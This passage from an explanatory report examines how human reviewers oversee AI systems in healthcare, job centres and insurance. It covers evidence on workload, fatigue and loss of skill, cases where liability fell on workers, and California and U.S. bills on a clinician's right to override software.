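The 44% cut in readings amounts to few radiologist jobs. Screening 100,000 women with two readings each takes 200,000 readings, and the software would remove about 88,000 of them. If each reading takes a minute, that saves about 1,470 hours, or one radiologist's work for a year. A hospital short of radiologists can use those hours for other patients, and the trial did not measure whether any hospital employed fewer radiologists.

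### Job centres, recruiters and managers

From 2014, clerks in Poland's job centres entered an unemployed person's answers to a questionnaire, and software assigned that person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, a rare public figure for how often front-line staff overrule a system. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the digital rights group Panoptykon, describes the system.

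The low override rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, but the clerks' working conditions discouraged overrides. Although Polish law let them change a profile, they had little time to question one and might have to justify the change to a supervisor. The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

Recruiters and managers face similar pressures, but employers rarely publish how often they depart from a score. Reviewing a score can also take longer than it seems. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson (2026) describes a worker who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. Her voice is hoarse, and she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. A manager can confirm her low score in seconds by looking at the dashboard, but would have to listen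 to the calls to find out whether the software has misjudged her voice. A manager with 20 other people to supervise and no extra time is more likely to check only the dashboard. California's SB 947 allows this, because a reviewer may corroborate a decision with the data that produced the score.

### Workload, fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewing an AI system's work can cancel out the time the system was meant to save. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) studied doctors in San Diego who received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The doctors spent about 22% more time reading and no less time writing, and their replies were about 18% longer. Garcia and colleagues (2024) also found no time savings at Stanford, but clinicians there reported less mental load and exhaustion after they began using the drafts. Checking a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes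 as long.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker for diagnosis. In a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists, Liu and colleagues (2024) found burnout in 40.9% of those who regularly used AI and 38.6% of those who didn't. The gap is small, and the survey can't show what caused it. Busy hospitals may be more likely to buy AI, and their radiologists may already have been more tired.

People seem to pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in the United States whose software showed reminders during appointments. With each additional reminder in an appointment, the clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. These tools were simpler than today's AI systems, but the result matters for any hospital that keeps adding oversight duties to the same doctor's screen, even if each one looks manageable by itself.

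The most worrying evidence concerns loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help experienced doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain part of the fall. If AI use did cause it, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the system's mistakes may be weakening the skill they need to do so.

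Hospitals could have doctors handle some cases without AI, which would preserve their skill but reduce the time the system saves. None of the laws described above requires this.

Much less is known about pay and turnover. No published study appears to follow reviewers' wages or resignations before and after an oversight duty took effect, so Khan's prediction of lower pay remains untested. Such a study would have to separate the effect of the duty from that of the AI system, which usually arrives at about the same time.

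### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human version instead protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

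In a later case, the worker was partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee who was supposed to monitor the road was looking at her phone. Federal investigators identified her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The employee was the only one to face a criminal charge, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although it had made the failure more likely.

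Oversight laws can put more workers in this position by attaching a named person to each decision. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a letter from Cigna, signed by a medical director, refusing to pay for a $350 blood test. ProPublica found that the same director had refused about 60,000 claims that month. The PxDx list had selected the claim, and Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. An independent doctor later found the test medically necessary, and the mistake was much easier to trace to the director who signed the letter than to the people who had designed the process.

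### Who is liable when a reviewer misses an error

California's legislature tried to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming health workers. Its bill AB 2575 covered software that helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a company that developed or deployed such software could not argue that it was no longer liable for harm because a health worker had failed to override the software.

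If a hospital's software had ranked a patient with sepsis as low-risk and a nurse had accepted the ranking, AB 2575 would not have let the hospital escape liability altogether by blaming the nurse. The hospital could still have argued that she was partly at fault, and the bill did not protect her from a malpractice claim. The final text protected health workers only indirectly, by keeping the hospital and the developer in the case, although Khan had described the bill in August as protecting workers from liability.

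AB 2575 would also have banned employers from punishing health workers solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. Because of the word "solely", a hospital could have defended itself by saying that it had disciplined a nurse for working slowly, but not by citing a policy that required her to accept the software's output.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post by the physician Azra Bihorac, he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, and he did not discuss the liability clause. The objection is only partly convincing. The bill stated that the commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, but it would have been hard to judge a hospital's reason for disciplining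 a nurse without considering whether her override was sensible.

The vetoed bill was one of two that California's unions lost out of the nine AI bills they had pushed for that year, Johnson reports, and both would have protected health workers. On the same day as the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians can exercise independent judgement when software informs their care. Bihorac points out that this doesn't settle what happens when their judgement means resisting a system that the hospital has bought and encourages everyone to use. Nurses in California will have a legal basis for disagreeing with the software, but not the specific protection from punishment that AB 2575 would have given them.

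The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require employers to let health professionals override an AI system when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025. Employers could not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise professionals for overriding the system. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations. The bill also covers professionals who decide on insurance coverage, such as Cigna's medical directors.

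Employers could not share data on how often a particular professional overrides the system, which would make it harder to put overrides on a monthly scorecard. The ban does not apply in malpractice or negligence cases, so a patient's lawyer could still use the records to show that a doctor had ignored a correct warning or accepted a wrong one.

The bill would create some work by requiring employers to train their health professionals and set up a committee that meets at least quarterly, with at least as many non-managers as managers. At a hospital with 2,000 health professionals, one hour of training each would take 2,000 hours, or about 1.3 full-time equivalents, and most of that time would come out of existing shifts. The bill had not become law by August 2026, when LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) listed no action on it since its introduction.

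A 2026 proposal from the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta addresses the reviewer's own liability. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) sets out her argument, which compares Spanish and French law. A signature is not enough to make the reviewer liable. The reviewer must have had effective control, which requires four things:

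- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

A doctor who sees only a diagnosis code may lack the information to meet the first condition, and a clerk who needs a supervisor's approval for every change may lack the authority to meet the last. Records of who saw what, and when, help to show that these conditions were met, but they don't give the reviewer control.

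Even if a reviewer had control and was careless, the injured person must also show that the carelessness caused the harm to hold the reviewer liable. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of *loss of chance*, which compensates people for losing a chance of a better outcome. If a careful reviewer would have caught an error 40% of the time, a patient who suffered €50,000 of harm might receive €20,000.

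Under her proposal, when the reviewer lacked control, a court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the time allowed per case or the information on the screen, rather than automatically holding the deployer or provider liable. This is fairer than blaming whoever is left, but it could leave an injured patient with no one to sue if responsibility is spread across a hospital, a software company and several contractors. AB 2575 would have been easier for a patient to rely on because it took the blunter approach of preventing the hospital and the developer from using one particular excuse.

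### Whether reserved tasks and union contracts have saved jobs

Unions hoped AB 2575 would protect jobs as well as reviewers. In a press release from National Nurses United (2026), union leader Lorena Gonzalez said the bill would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". But the final text would not have stopped a hospital from employing fewer nurses, as long as those who remained could override the software.

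AB 1979 may do more for employment, although its effect on jobs attracted less attention. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, and from using AI to guide unlicensed staff through one. Without the second ban, a hospital could replace a nurse with an aide whose tablet explains how to assess a patient, without fully automating the work. The ban covers the kind of substitution that followed minimum staffing laws for nursing homes.

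It is too early to know whether such laws save jobs. Khan and Bernhardt describe the aims of laws that keep AI from replacing therapists in Illinois or school counsellors in Nevada, but give no employment figures from before and after. The laws may also have come before many employers were ready to make the replacement, in which case employment would not have fallen yet even without them. A useful study would compare, over several years, the number of therapists per patient in Illinois with the number in similar states without such a law.

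According to Khan and Bernhardt, New York's FAIR News Act requires employers to get workers' consent and give them an opportunity to bargain before using their creative work to train generative AI. Similar requirements could matter to reviewers, whose corrections can also become training data.

Union contracts can be more specific than laws. Khan calls them "crucial templates" because unions negotiate review provisions for the workplaces where their members use the technology. For example, a contract could give claims reviewers at least ten minutes per file and let the union file a grievance if the employer allows less. The minimum hours of review work could then be calculated from the number of files. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so contracts alone would leave most reviewers uncovered.

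The best-known AI clauses come from outside the three fields above. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. Television writing jobs still fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, by the guild's count. The strike and the studios' cuts to production explain much of that fall, so it doesn't show that the clauses failed. The clauses may have saved some of the remaining jobs, but they didn't require studios to commission more programmes.
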